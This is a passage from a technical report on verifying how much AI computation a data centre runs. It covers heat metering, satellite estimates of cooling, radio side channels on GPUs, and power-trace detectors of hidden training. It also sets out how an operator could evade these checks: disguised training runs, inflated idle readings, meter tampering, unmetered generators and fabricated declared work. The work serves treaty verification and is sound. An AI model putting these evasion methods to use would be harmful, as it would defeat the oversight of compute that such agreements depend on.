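The heat capacity of water is about 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree Celsius, so removing 1 megawatt of heat with a 10 °C rise takes 1,000,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10), or about 24 kilograms of water a second. A heat meter has a flow sensor, thermometers on the pipes entering and leaving the hall, and a calculator that uses their readings to total the heat removed.

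An error of 0.1 °C changes the result by 1 per cent when the temperature rise is 10 °C and by 2 per cent when it is 5 °C. Doubling the flow halves the rise, so an operator could make the check less accurate by pumping the coolant faster.

The European standard for heat meters, EN 1434, sets separate error limits for the flow sensor, the thermometers and the calculator. For a class 2 meter designed for temperature differences down to 3 °C, running at its full rated flow with a 10 °C rise, the limits are about 2.0, 1.4 and 0.8 per cent. These add up to an allowed error of 4.2 per cent, about eight times the 0.5 per cent typical of a utility's electricity meter.

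In a 1-megawatt hall, 4.2 per cent is 42 kilowatts, enough to power about five servers like the one Latif and colleagues measured, or 40 H100s at full load. Measuring for longer would not remove an error that is always in the same direction. A verifier could do better by comparing heat with electricity during an inspection, when it can check every supply cable, and then watching for later changes in the ratio. The remaining uncertainty would come from drift in the instruments and changes in the cooling system.

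The verifier also has to know what the coolant is. Operators often add propylene glycol to prevent corrosion and microbial growth, and a mixture of one-quarter glycol carries roughly 5 per cent less heat per kilogram than water. If an operator declared this mixture but used plain water, the calculated heat would be about 5 per cent too low. The verifier can prevent this error by sampling the coolant.

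### Air cooling and evaporation

Few data halls remove all their heat by liquid. If liquid cooling covered only the chips and their memory in one of Meta's 36-chip racks, air would carry away 38 per cent of the heat, and a 15 per cent error in measuring that portion would change the total heat reading by almost 6 per cent.

Air is much harder to meter than water. Removing 1 megawatt of heat with a 10 °C temperature rise takes about 83 cubic metres of air a second, compared with 24 litres of water. The air also moves at different speeds and temperatures across a duct, and some of it leaks out through doors and gaps. Where fans blow the air through coils of chilled water, the verifier can avoid most of these problems by metering the water in the coils.

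A cooling tower evaporates some of its water, which absorbs about 2.4 million joules per kilogram. Most of the heat then leaves in the vapour, and the outgoing air may be only a little warmer than the air around it. A thermometer in the outgoing air would miss most of the heat, so the meter belongs on the water pipes leading to the tower.

The cooling tower's water use is a rougher check. If evaporation removed all the heat, a 1-megawatt hall would use about 36 tonnes of water a day. In practice, some of the heat goes into warming the air, and that share changes with the weather.

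### Looking for heat from outside the site

A verifier without access to the cooling pipes can use satellite thermal images to look for heat, but these show only surface temperatures. To estimate the heat output in megawatts, the verifier would also need to know the wind, the humidity and the airflow through the coolers.

Sharp images and accurate temperatures also tend to come from different satellites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes this trade-off for undersea computing equipment. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite, takes thermal images by day and night that show details down to 3.5 metres, but it senses mid-wave infrared. Measuring the sea's absolute temperature requires two longer-wave channels to correct for water vapour in the air. Satellites with those channels produce much less detailed images.

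The same paper cites a 2006 demonstration in which satellites tracked warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear power station for up to 100 kilometres. The station generated about 5,900 megawatts and released its warm water at one point on the surface. An underwater data centre would release far less heat, and at depth the sea would dilute it before it reached the surface.

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group tracks AI data centres, lists thermal images from drones among its sources. The images help show when a site is running and what cooling equipment it has, but Epoch AI does not calculate power from them.

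### Estimating power from visible cooling equipment

For power, Epoch AI counts the coolers in ordinary satellite and aerial photographs. It fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, relating a unit's capacity to its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. The calculation is then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

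IT power is the power the computing equipment uses. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. To get the whole site's peak power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and usually by 1.4 for others.

The closest published match between Epoch AI's cooling model and a reference value is for Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. From seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, the model gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling, and the flow rate in a permit document converts to about 212 megawatts. Where the reference was less direct, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model gave between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using these references, so they are not an independent test. It estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor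 of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. The product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two.

Epoch AI compared six sources, including company statements, cooling equipment and chip numbers, to estimate the power of each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

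Misidentifying the type of cooler can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

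Even a correct estimate gives the power that the coolers could handle, which may be well above what the chips use on a given day, partly because operators install spare units. Since the estimate can also be off by a factor of 1.4, a site that declared 100 megawatts and used 130 would probably not stand out. The method is better at finding a large undeclared site, or one several times larger than declared.

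Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a site can be before its coolers stop giving it away. Their argument compares the equipment with the building it serves:

- At about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, a site can fit in 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building is unusual.
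- At 1 megawatt, air-cooled chillers are enough, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same ones.
- At 100 kilowatts, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

A satellite-image classifier built by Joshua Clymer recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample was small, and none of this evidence accounts for an operator who hides the coolers.

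Exhaust gases can reveal a site's own power plant. The Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, which has about 770,000 GPUs and needs nearly 1 gigawatt, gets power from a dedicated gas plant about 1.5 kilometres away. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) tracked the plant's growing emissions with a NASA satellite instrument that scans the United States every hour. The emissions rose far above the levels expected from the plant's permit.

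Nitrogen oxide emissions are good evidence of generation that a grid meter would miss, but a poor measure of how much electricity was generated. They depend on the turbines and their pollution controls as well as on the fuel burned, so high emissions could mean more electricity or dirtier combustion.

### Reading the clock from radio emissions

Magnetic and radio emissions may carry information that electricity and heat totals lack, including the chip's clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing an antenna beside the rack, though they did not test the idea. A circuit that switches at a given frequency radiates at that frequency and its multiples, so the verifier could find the clock speed from the radio signal, then use it to infer the voltage. If the clock speed were known, rerunning the declared work would lower the limit on hidden computation from about 1 to 0.34.

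Security researchers did the laboratory studies of these emissions, aiming to steal information about AI models. Some of the most detailed results need a sensor almost touching the hardware. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable and recorded the magnetic field as the current rose and fell. From one query, they could reconstruct a neural network's layers and their settings, provided they knew the dimensions of the input. The signal followed the chip's changing workload but did not give its clock speed.

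Radio signals travel further, but a GPU's strongest ones come from its memory clock. The energy per operation is tied to the separate core clock, which drives the cores that do the arithmetic. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Graphics Peeping Unit*, tested six consumer cards from NVIDIA and AMD. They could easily pick up the memory clock, in many cases from more than 6 metres away, but could hardly detect the core clock.

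The memory clock is a poor substitute for the core clock, because it usually stays fixed while the core clock and voltage vary. GPUs do deliberately vary the memory clock, but only slightly, to meet limits on radio interference. On one AMD card, this spread a 2,000-megahertz signal over about 10 megahertz. If GPUs varied the core clock in the same way, a spread of half a per cent would hardly affect the voltage estimate, but it would make a faint signal harder to find.

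*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also relied on memory activity. The researchers recorded 141,000 runs of neural networks on five consumer GPUs, from up to 6 metres away and through walls. Their system identified the number and types of layers with 97.6 per cent accuracy and the layers' settings with 94.0 per cent. The memory clocks of all five cards were above the receiver's 6-gigahertz limit, but the system still worked because memory activity spread the signal over a wide band. Such a broad signal helps to identify the work but cannot be used to measure clock speed.

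In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) came closer than the other studies to measuring the core clock. They tuned a receiver to 2,565 megahertz, the standard boost speed of the NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer card. They placed the antenna 25 centimetres from the chip with the computer's glass panel removed, and 100 centimetres away with the glass in between. The signal varied with the data the chip was processing. The memory's radiation was much stronger. They expect that greater distances would require a specialised antenna.

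Their results also show why a signal at one frequency does not establish the clock speed. When the card processed 128 inputs at once, its clock rose about 12 per cent to 2,865 megahertz, yet the receiver still picked up a slightly weaker signal at 2,565 megahertz. Horvath and colleagues knew which frequency to listen to, but a verifier would have to search for it and work out how long the chip spent at each speed.

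None of the three radio studies used data-centre chips in a full rack, where dozens of chips may run at almost the same frequency inside metal enclosures. They also did not test whether an operator could mislead the receiver, for instance by transmitting a false clock signal. An operator might also modify a chip to run at a lower voltage than its specifications give for its clock speed, and then even a correct clock reading would lead to a wrong estimate of the energy per operation.

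An operator might refuse an antenna because it could reasonably fear that a device installed to read the clock would also leak the model. Horvath and colleagues held a probe close to the exposed chip of a small NVIDIA computer and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a simple neural network. The 4090's signal, measured at a distance, also varied with the weights of a language model. A usable device might therefore have to process the signal inside a sealed unit and report only the clock frequency.

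## Reading the power trace to tell what kind of work ran

An electricity meter that reads several times a second produces a trace, a record of how power rises and falls. Two workloads that use the same energy can leave very different traces, so a verifier may be able to tell what kind of work ran even when the total energy leaves the amount of work uncertain. This matters where a licence or law counts only training. The trace could also strengthen the energy check by exposing an operator who claims that electricity used for a secret training run went to text generation.

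Four studies from June to November 2026 tested how well a power trace shows what kind of work ran. Three measured real chips, no more than eight at a time. The fourth covered a whole facility but simulated its power use.

### The training cycle

A training run repeats a short cycle called an iteration. Each chip runs its own batch of data through the model and computes gradients, which indicate how the weights should change to reduce the model's errors. The chips then exchange and combine their gradients, and all must wait for the exchange to finish before starting the next iteration.

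Chips draw much more power when computing than when communicating, as Choukse, Warrier and colleagues explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*. When tens of thousands of chips switch between the two in sync, a whole site's power draw rises and falls once per training iteration.

Estimates of the swing differ. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new design for rack power supplies, reports that an H100's power falls by 80 per cent almost instantly when communication begins. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, used an average fall of 30 per cent to model the effect on the grid. In their model, computing fills 55 to 80 per cent of each iteration, and a run completes 0.5 to 1.5 iterations a second. At one iteration a second, a run that drew 100 megawatts while computing would drop to about 70 megawatts for 0.2 to 0.45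 seconds of every second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a wider range of 0.2 to 3 iterations a second.

Ko and Zhu based their figures on published studies of chips and servers because measurements from the newest data centres were not public. Ardestani and colleagues do describe large synchronised power swings in Meta's training clusters and report that software could smooth them out.

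A spectrum, which shows how strongly a trace varies at each frequency, makes this cycle easy to find. A run at 0.9 iterations a second goes through 270 similar cycles in five minutes, which add up to a narrow peak, or line, at 0.9 hertz (cycles per second). Text generation also has a rhythm, since the chips produce tokens step by step. But the server adds and removes users' requests at every step, so the variation in power spreads over a broad band of frequencies and forms no steady line.

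In practice, a run's iteration frequency varies, because every iteration waits for the slowest chip. One overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of per cent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. A test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency can then miss the run.

### Finding the cycle in a building's power

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows the line as it moves. They adapted it from methods for tracking submarines by sound and for finding faint gravitational waves. They had no measured facility traces, so they simulated them with their own model of text generation and Ko and Zhu's model of training. In each simulated training trace, one large run accounted for 90 per cent of the AI equipment's peak power, and eight smaller jobs shared the rest. In the comparison traces,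 text generation replaced the large run.

The detector, called a tracker, cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and computes a spectrum for each. It looks only at frequencies from 0.3 to 1.7 hertz, in steps of 0.0625. For each frequency in each frame, it calculates a contrast, the natural logarithm of the power at that frequency divided by the frame's median power. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

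score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps the path moves) ÷ number of frames

The penalty for moving lets the path follow a slowly drifting line but stops it from jumping between random peaks. The team set the alarm threshold at a score of about 0.91, which 1 per cent of the text-generation traces exceeded. A path that never moved would reach that score if its power were typically about 2.5 times the median.

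When the simulated runs were not disguised, the tracker detected all 200 of them if the rate of iterations varied by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96 per cent if it varied by 1.5 hertz. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs with a steady rate but only 23 per cent when the rate varied by 0.4 hertz. The best possible test for these simulations, which requires exact knowledge of both kinds of workload, detected every run.

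The meter can be simple, but it has to be fast. Detection stayed near 100 per cent when the meter took at least two readings a second, and fell to 33 per cent at one reading a second. Each reading could average the power over at most half a second. Averaging over a whole second cut detection to 32 per cent, because it cancels out a wave that repeats once a second. Meta's rack readings, which are one-second averages, and a utility's 15-minute records would therefore be unsuitable.

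Two readings a second is also barely enough. A meter can properly record only waves slower than half its reading rate, which here is 1 hertz. Faster waves show up at false, lower frequencies, and the tracker often detected runs from those. A meter that filtered out the faster waves would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band.

A meter without such a filter can also pick up waves unrelated to AI. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes an oscillation of 14.7 to 14.8 hertz that the US utility Dominion observed for about two hours in an area with many data centres. The facility's owner traced it to backup power equipment. At two instantaneous readings a second, a 14.7-hertz wave would look like a 0.7-hertz one, in the middle of the training band.

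### Disguised runs

Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings. The tracker found at least 95 per cent of runs in 43 of the 46 settings. Only one kind of disguise hid more than a quarter of the five-minute windows. The table compares the two most effective forms of that disguise.

| | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows that escaped detection | 55% | 73% |
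| Extra compute needed to train equally well | 267% | 93% |
| Runs detected within one hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs detected within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs detected within 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

Neither form was expected to slow the chips down, but both make training less efficient because the model learns less from each operation. The team measured this efficiency penalty by training a small language model, with 30 million parameters, on one A100, and does not know whether the penalty would be similar for a frontier model. Tuning the training settings for form B reduced its penalty from 93 to 81 per cent.

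The table's results for longer periods combine evidence from many windows. Raising an alarm at every suspicious window would cause too many false alarms, because an honest site produces 288 five-minute windows a day and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about three of them. The team instead compared each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows of honest work and found p, roughly the share that scored at least as high. They converted p into a factor, 1 ÷ (2√p), and multiplied the factors together as the day went on, raising an alarm when the product passed 1,000.

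An ordinary window with p of 0.5 has a factor of about 0.7, so honest work tends to shrink the product. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 has a factor of about 35, and two such windows are enough to raise an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days of honest work, the test gave three false alarms.

Running the test for longer would not necessarily catch the remaining 13 per cent of form B runs. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up on average, so the test would not have flagged them however long it ran. The test also assumes that honest windows are independent of each other. At a real site, equipment that malfunctions for weeks could set off many false alarms in a row.

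On A100s running fp16, the extra 93 per cent of compute would raise the electricity used by a run of 10^26 operations from 31–61 gigawatt-hours to about 60–118. The operator would have to attribute the added electricity to declared work, so the disguise that works best against the tracker also makes the energy check harder to pass.

### Classifying the work on a single chip

The iteration cycle isn't a reliable sign of training for a probe next to one chip, because a chip that trains alone has no other chips to wait for. Kimpson and colleagues found that the cycle changed the power draw of a busy A100 by only a few watts out of about 370. Researchers studying single chips look for other signs of training with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort traces into categories.

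For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one H200 and took about 10 million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip. Their classifier first labels a trace as AI or non-AI work, then labels AI work as training or inference (running a finished model).

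The classifier was right 97 per cent of the time on models left out of its examples, compared with 55 per cent for always answering "training". The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the chip applies the gradients to the weights. Memory speed probably limits this step, so the chip briefly draws less power. Very fast readings mattered little, since accuracy was still 95 per cent when the rate was cut to about 38,000 readings a second.

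All the inference in this test was prompt reading. That made this a strict test of telling inference from training, since both involve large matrix multiplications, but the test left out text generation, which is much of what a chatbot service does.

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of training under four disguises. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained on examples that included the other three. The classifier detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time and the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for the dip from the optimizer update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 per cent. On the four models where they measured the slowdown, the disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so the same training would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

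In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chip's own readings instead of an external probe. Every second, they logged nine measurements, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. Their 1,404 runs covered nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop card to B200s in eight-GPU servers.

The pattern over time was essential for telling training from other work, because the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was not enough on its own. In a separate test on an H100, 35 per cent of 286 inference and other non-training set-ups had a ratio within the range for training.

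Their classifier was right on 98.2 per cent of 30-second windows. It wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of windows without training as training. At a site with 10,000 chips and no training, it would flag around 300 chips in each window, although a verifier could lower that number by accepting more missed training runs.

Over five rounds, the researchers invented disguises and then retrained the classifier to catch them. They ended with 20 families of disguise and tested each on a classifier trained only on the others. Detection was at least 90 per cent for 15 families and 43 per cent for the hardest. It rose to at least 99.6 per cent when training was spread over several GPUs. That is encouraging because frontier training uses many chips, but the test covered no more than eight GPUs in one server.

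Rahman and Tajdari say the method needs tamper-resistant hardware to stop an operator from forging or replaying the readings. An independent meter would also help. On one desktop computer, they compared the GPU's power readings with those from a smart plug at the wall during 49 workloads. The plug's reading was usually higher by 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work, but by 180 to 230 watts for some disguised runs, which also kept the main processor busy and so drew extra power that the GPU's readings would not show.

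### Checking a trace against declared work

A classifier that detects training relies on examples that may not match what an operator does. A signature check instead flags any trace that does not resemble recordings of the operator's declared work. The check itself needs no examples of forbidden work, and an operator disguising such work has to make its trace resemble the declared work, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

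Kimpson tested this with the coil he fitted around an H200's supply cable. He recorded 23.4 hours of work with a small language model of 168 million parameters. The declared work was text generation, prompt reading and idling.

The check's reference consists of two separate sets of recordings. An algorithm uses the first set, called the fit, to learn what declared work looks like, and then scores every five-second window by how unusual it is. The second set, called the threshold set, contains recordings of declared work. The alarm threshold is the score that 95 per cent of the windows in this second set fall below.

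With a complete reference, the check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of training windows, including those disguised in five different ways. It wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of text-generation windows and 0.1 per cent of idle ones on the test day.

Kimpson then ran the check continuously, with an alarm set to go off when at least three of five successive windows were flagged. The test day contained 188 episodes of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, hidden within declared text generation. The check detected all of them. For episodes that began while no alarm was active, the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds.

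The false-alarm results are less certain. The monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. Those hours included less than half an hour of declared text generation, with no false alarms, so the true rate during text generation could still be as high as about six an hour. Some hidden training also scored close to the detection threshold of 0.629. The disguised run most like declared work had a lowest score of 0.658, and slightly different recordings could have raised the threshold to as much as 0.641.

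A classifier trained on examples of both declared work and training did almost as well as the signature check when the examples came from the same chip, but was much less reliable when they came from elsewhere. Kimpson rebuilt two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's published traces and applied them to his own recordings. One, trained on disguised as well as ordinary work, caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with declared inference, but it labelled every window of honest prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of those windows but missed one of the three runs completely. A verifier could not have predicted from either set of examples which result to expect.

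### When the reference is wrong

The signature check depends on the quality of its reference, which the verifier has to record on chips the operator controls. An inspector might forget to record one kind of declared work, or an operator might secretly train while the inspector is recording. Kimpson divides the resulting failures into loud and silent ones. A loud failure sets off alarms on honest work, so the verifier knows that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms on honest work, so the verifier sees no sign of a problem.

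| State of the reference | Hidden training | Alarms on declared work | Known training as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes found | One in 8.8 hours | 100% flagged |
| Text generation only; idling missing from both parts | Detected, but an alarm was already on for 164 of 188 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Unnecessary, since the fault is obvious |
| Idling in the threshold set but missing from the fit | All 188 episodes missed | None | 0.17% flagged, which exposes the fault |
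| Training in about 5% of the threshold set | Hardest disguised run missed completely | Fewer than with a clean reference | At least 99.66% flagged, so the fault stays hidden |
| Training in 7% of the fit | Ordinary full fine-tuning missed completely | Fewer than with a clean reference | Depends on the kind of training used as the test |

The silent failures have two causes. First, if the threshold set contains work that is missing from the fitting data, that work scores as unusual and raises the threshold. In the idling example, the threshold rose from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores of all the hidden training. Training in the threshold set also raises the threshold. Second, if the fitting data contains training, the algorithm learns to treat training as normal and gives it a low score.

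The verifier can catch some of these faults by running work it knows to be training and checking that the alarm goes off. One such test would reveal the problem in the idling example. It would not reveal the problem in the example where the threshold set contained training, because ordinary training still set off the alarm at the raised threshold and the disguised run did not. Kimpson therefore recommends testing with training that resembles the declared work as closely as an operator's hidden training might.

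The last row of the table shows why the verifier should also vary its tests. After the monitor was fitted to data that included some full fine-tuning (continued training of an existing model on new data), it missed all further full fine-tuning. It still flagged every window of a lighter kind of fine-tuning, which changes only a small number of added weights, so a verifier who tested only with that kind would think the monitor was working.

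The recordings also need to span several days. A reference that Kimpson built from four minutes of text generation on one day flagged 29 per cent of text generation from other days as unusual. The larger reference, recorded over several sessions, did not have this problem with text generation.

Most importantly, the verifier has to witness the recording and make sure that no training takes place during it. Kimpson compares this to nuclear warhead inspections, where inspectors must first establish that the template they compare an item with is authentic. His study used one small model. An operator with many models and changing demand would have far more work to declare and record, and he did not test how well the check would work in that case.

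### What an alarm establishes

An alarm from the signature check means only that the chip did something the operator had not declared. Undeclared scientific computing kept Kimpson's monitor in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time, while the classifier gave no alarms. An alarm should lead to an investigation, as an anomaly does in a nuclear inspection, because the operator may have made a mistake or changed its work for a good reason.

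An alarm from the facility tracker means that something in the building follows a training-like schedule. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads with a similar rhythm, including a power controller, a non-AI program and text generation with regular bursts of requests. Three decision rules, each more elaborate than the tracker alone, wrongly labelled at least 97 per cent of the traces from all five loads as training.

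Some periodic signals in the power trace could occur at an honest site. Servers that only read prompts, or that evaluate a model in bulk, may repeat the same steps at regular intervals. The A100's own power controls produced a line in the power spectrum between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz when the chip's load varied. At a large site, that line should be weak compared with the signal from synchronised training, because the controls of separate chips don't act in step. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of such lines for each facility, although an operator who knew the list could exploit it.

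No sensor can settle every case, because a program can carry out every step of training and then throw away the result. Its power trace would be the same as that of real training, so the trace can't prove that the run produced a model. An operator who wants to hide training would gain nothing by doing this.

The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. Ansari notes that companies increasingly improve a model's results by using more computation during inference, and that the power patterns of training and inference may grow more alike. A licence that counted only training would then miss some of the computation that matters, even if the verifier could identify training perfectly.

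### Why the trace gives no operation count

None of these methods measures how many operations ran, because the same trace, like the same energy total, could come from many low-energy operations or fewer high-energy ones.

The detectors also discard much of the information about a run's size. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier and Kimpson's signature check use only features that don't depend on signal strength. The facility tracker compares each frequency with the median of its own frame, so a small run and a much larger one could get similar scores if each accounted for most of the power behind its meter. Iteration time doesn't indicate size either, since a one-second iteration can involve any number of chips.

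This is a serious limitation for rules that permit training below a threshold. A company allowed to train small models would produce a training line legitimately, and the tracker could not show whether the run stayed below the threshold. Kimpson and colleagues say that checking this requires the total energy, which puts only a weak limit on how much computation could be hidden.

A trace could still make the energy calculation more precise by showing when a chip was training, so that the verifier could convert the electricity used in those hours separately. The verifier would also need to know the number format, which none of the four studies tried to identify from the trace.

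## Testing for an operator who masks hidden computation

An operator who wants to hide computation from an energy check has to make at least one of the verifier's figures wrong. It can falsify the figures for the energy the declared work uses, the measured overhead, the share of the building's power that goes to the chips, or the electricity supply, or it can tamper with the meter or the declaration itself. Kimpson and colleagues tried reducing the energy that declared work uses on an A100, but nobody appears to have run a comparable trial of the other methods on AI hardware.

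### Declared work that uses less energy than the verifier allows

The verifier has to allow for honest data that takes a lot of energy to multiply, so an operator whose data takes little energy can use the difference for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues matched cheating runs to honest ones with the same total energy. As declared use rose from 10 to 21.6 per cent of the chip's capacity, hidden work rose from 19 to 41 per cent, or about 1.9 hidden operations for each declared one.

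The main drawback for the operator is that declared work on zeros, the lowest-energy data, produces nothing useful. Rerunning the work on the operator's actual data would expose the energy saving, provided the verifier knows the clock speed.

Lowering the chip's power limit also saves energy. Ardestani and colleagues projected that cutting a GB200's limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce its training speed by only 5 per cent. If the chip drew its full limit in both cases, the same training would use about 12 per cent less energy. Meta chose a limit of 960 watts when planning its site and later raised it to 1,020, so a low limit is not a sign of cheating. But a verifier who calibrated at 1,200 watts would allow such a site too much energy. The verifier therefore needs to know both the power limit and the clock speed, from a source the operator can't alter.

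### Electricity wasted during calibration

If a verifier measures idle power on one visit and subtracts it from later readings, the operator can inflate the measurement by wasting electricity during the visit, then use that much power for hidden work afterwards. This costs the operator only the electricity wasted during the visit. On the A100, each 10 watts of false overhead would hide int8 work equal to about 6 per cent of the chip's fp16 capacity.

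The operator can change the overhead at any time, so measuring it more carefully in a laboratory doesn't solve this problem. The laboratory figure is still useful as an upper limit, because the operator can't raise it during a visit. Within that limit, the verifier needs idle readings taken at the site, at times the operator doesn't choose.

### Power attributed to other equipment

Where the meter covers a whole building, the operator can attribute the chips' electricity use to cooling, storage or ordinary servers. In the plan for its 150-megawatt site, Meta allots supporting servers and storage 10 per cent as much power as the GPU racks, or about 12 megawatts. An operator who overstated that by a tenth could hide 1.2 megawatts, enough to run roughly 850 GB200s and their share of the rack equipment.

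Masking hidden work takes little effort if the computation runs on declared chips, because the operator only has to falsify the breakdown of the electricity use. Undeclared chips would also need space, network connections and cooling.

The best check depends on where the operator says the electricity went. If it blames chillers outside the hall, a heat reading inside the hall will be too high for the computing it declares. Heat readings won't help if it blames storage servers in the same hall, because they warm the coolant just as the chips do. The verifier would then need separate meters on the racks and an inventory of what they contain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that data centres with both AI and non-AI chips, or both older and newer chips, are harder to check.

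### Generators, batteries and second feeds

A meter on the grid connection does not record electricity from an on-site generator or from a second cable that bypasses the meter. With enough unmetered supply, the only limit on hidden computation is the number of chips.

An operator who powers hidden chips with generators needs fuel for them. On A100s, the chips alone would use 31 to 61 gigawatt-hours to perform 10^26 fp16 operations. Diesel generators produce roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so supplying that energy would take 8 to 15 million litres, or several hundred tanker loads. A gas pipeline would avoid the deliveries, but the turbines and their exhaust are hard to hide. Baker and colleagues recommend inspecting sites for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. They would also compare the metered power with the size of the electrical and cooling equipment and with the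 heat leaving the site.

A battery can only return the energy put into it, minus losses. If it charges through the meter, it changes when the site draws electricity, but the meter still records all of it. A battery that was full when monitoring began could add some unrecorded energy, but only once. For a 100-megawatt-hour battery, that would be at most about 0.3 per cent of the energy for the A100 run. The verifier can correct for it by reading the battery's charge at the start and end of the period.

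The battery's position affects what a meter records. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) proposes connecting storage in parallel with the data centre at the same grid connection. A meter on the grid side would then record the building and the storage together. To measure the building alone, the verifier needs a meter on the line between that connection and the building.

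### The meter and its records

An operator could tamper with the meter, replace it or alter its records. A large false reduction in recorded power would conflict with other evidence, but a small one might not. If a meter read 2 per cent low on an A100 drawing 300 watts, the unrecorded 6 watts could power hidden int8 work equal to nearly 4 per cent of the chip's fp16 capacity.

Tampering also requires people who might reveal it. Baker and colleagues expect that physically defeating monitoring devices would take hardware-security specialists and perhaps accomplices inside the data centre. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware-security researchers, including graduate students. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready to use, although how well these work depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they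 are.

A second meter at another point makes tampering harder, because an operator would have to falsify both sets of readings consistently. The readings from sealed rack meters should add up to the reading on the cable that feeds them, after a small allowance for losses. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, since meters can be inaccurate without it. Meta's own rack power supplies, for example, consistently read too high.

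### Declared work that never ran

An operator that skips the declared work can use its whole energy allowance for other computation. For example, if an operator declares that an A100 was 42 per cent used for an hour, the declared work, if done honestly, could have used up to about 1.0 megajoules. The operator could free half of that energy by running the work on low-energy data, or all of it, along with the chip's time, by skipping the work.

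The operator then needs convincing results for work the monitored chips didn't do. It could produce them on unmonitored chips elsewhere, which saves no computation overall but might free a large, well-connected cluster for training. It might also do less arithmetic than it declared. Kimpson and colleagues cite research showing that a "hollow" model can, with little computation, pass cryptographic proofs that a model ran. Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator could condense an AI workload into fewer chip-hours while keeping its power pattern, and they call for research on whether this is feasible.

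Surprise re-execution is the main check for fabricated results. If a tenth of the declared work were false, re-running 44 randomly chosen pieces would miss all of it less than 1 per cent of the time. The operator must commit to its records before the verifier chooses, for instance by submitting a hash of each piece. Baker and colleagues suggest sampling from these hashes without seeing the data. They estimate that storing the prompts and outputs of a large model adds about 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running it.

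A rerun also has to reproduce the original result, but rounding errors can change when a chip adds numbers in a different order. Some models also answer the same request differently depending on which other requests are processed with it. Baker and colleagues consider these problems solvable for text generation, by fixing the random seeds and batches and using integer arithmetic.

The verifier must check the code and data too, because a program could load finished weights hidden in its training data instead of learning them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the operator to split its training code into the standard steps of calculating the error, computing the gradients and updating the weights. The verifier would connect the steps itself and run each in isolation.

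A successful rerun doesn't show where or when the work originally ran, so genuine results from another site would pass. The verifier would need other evidence of the place and time, such as timestamped records of the data centre's network traffic.

### Power smoothing installed for the grid

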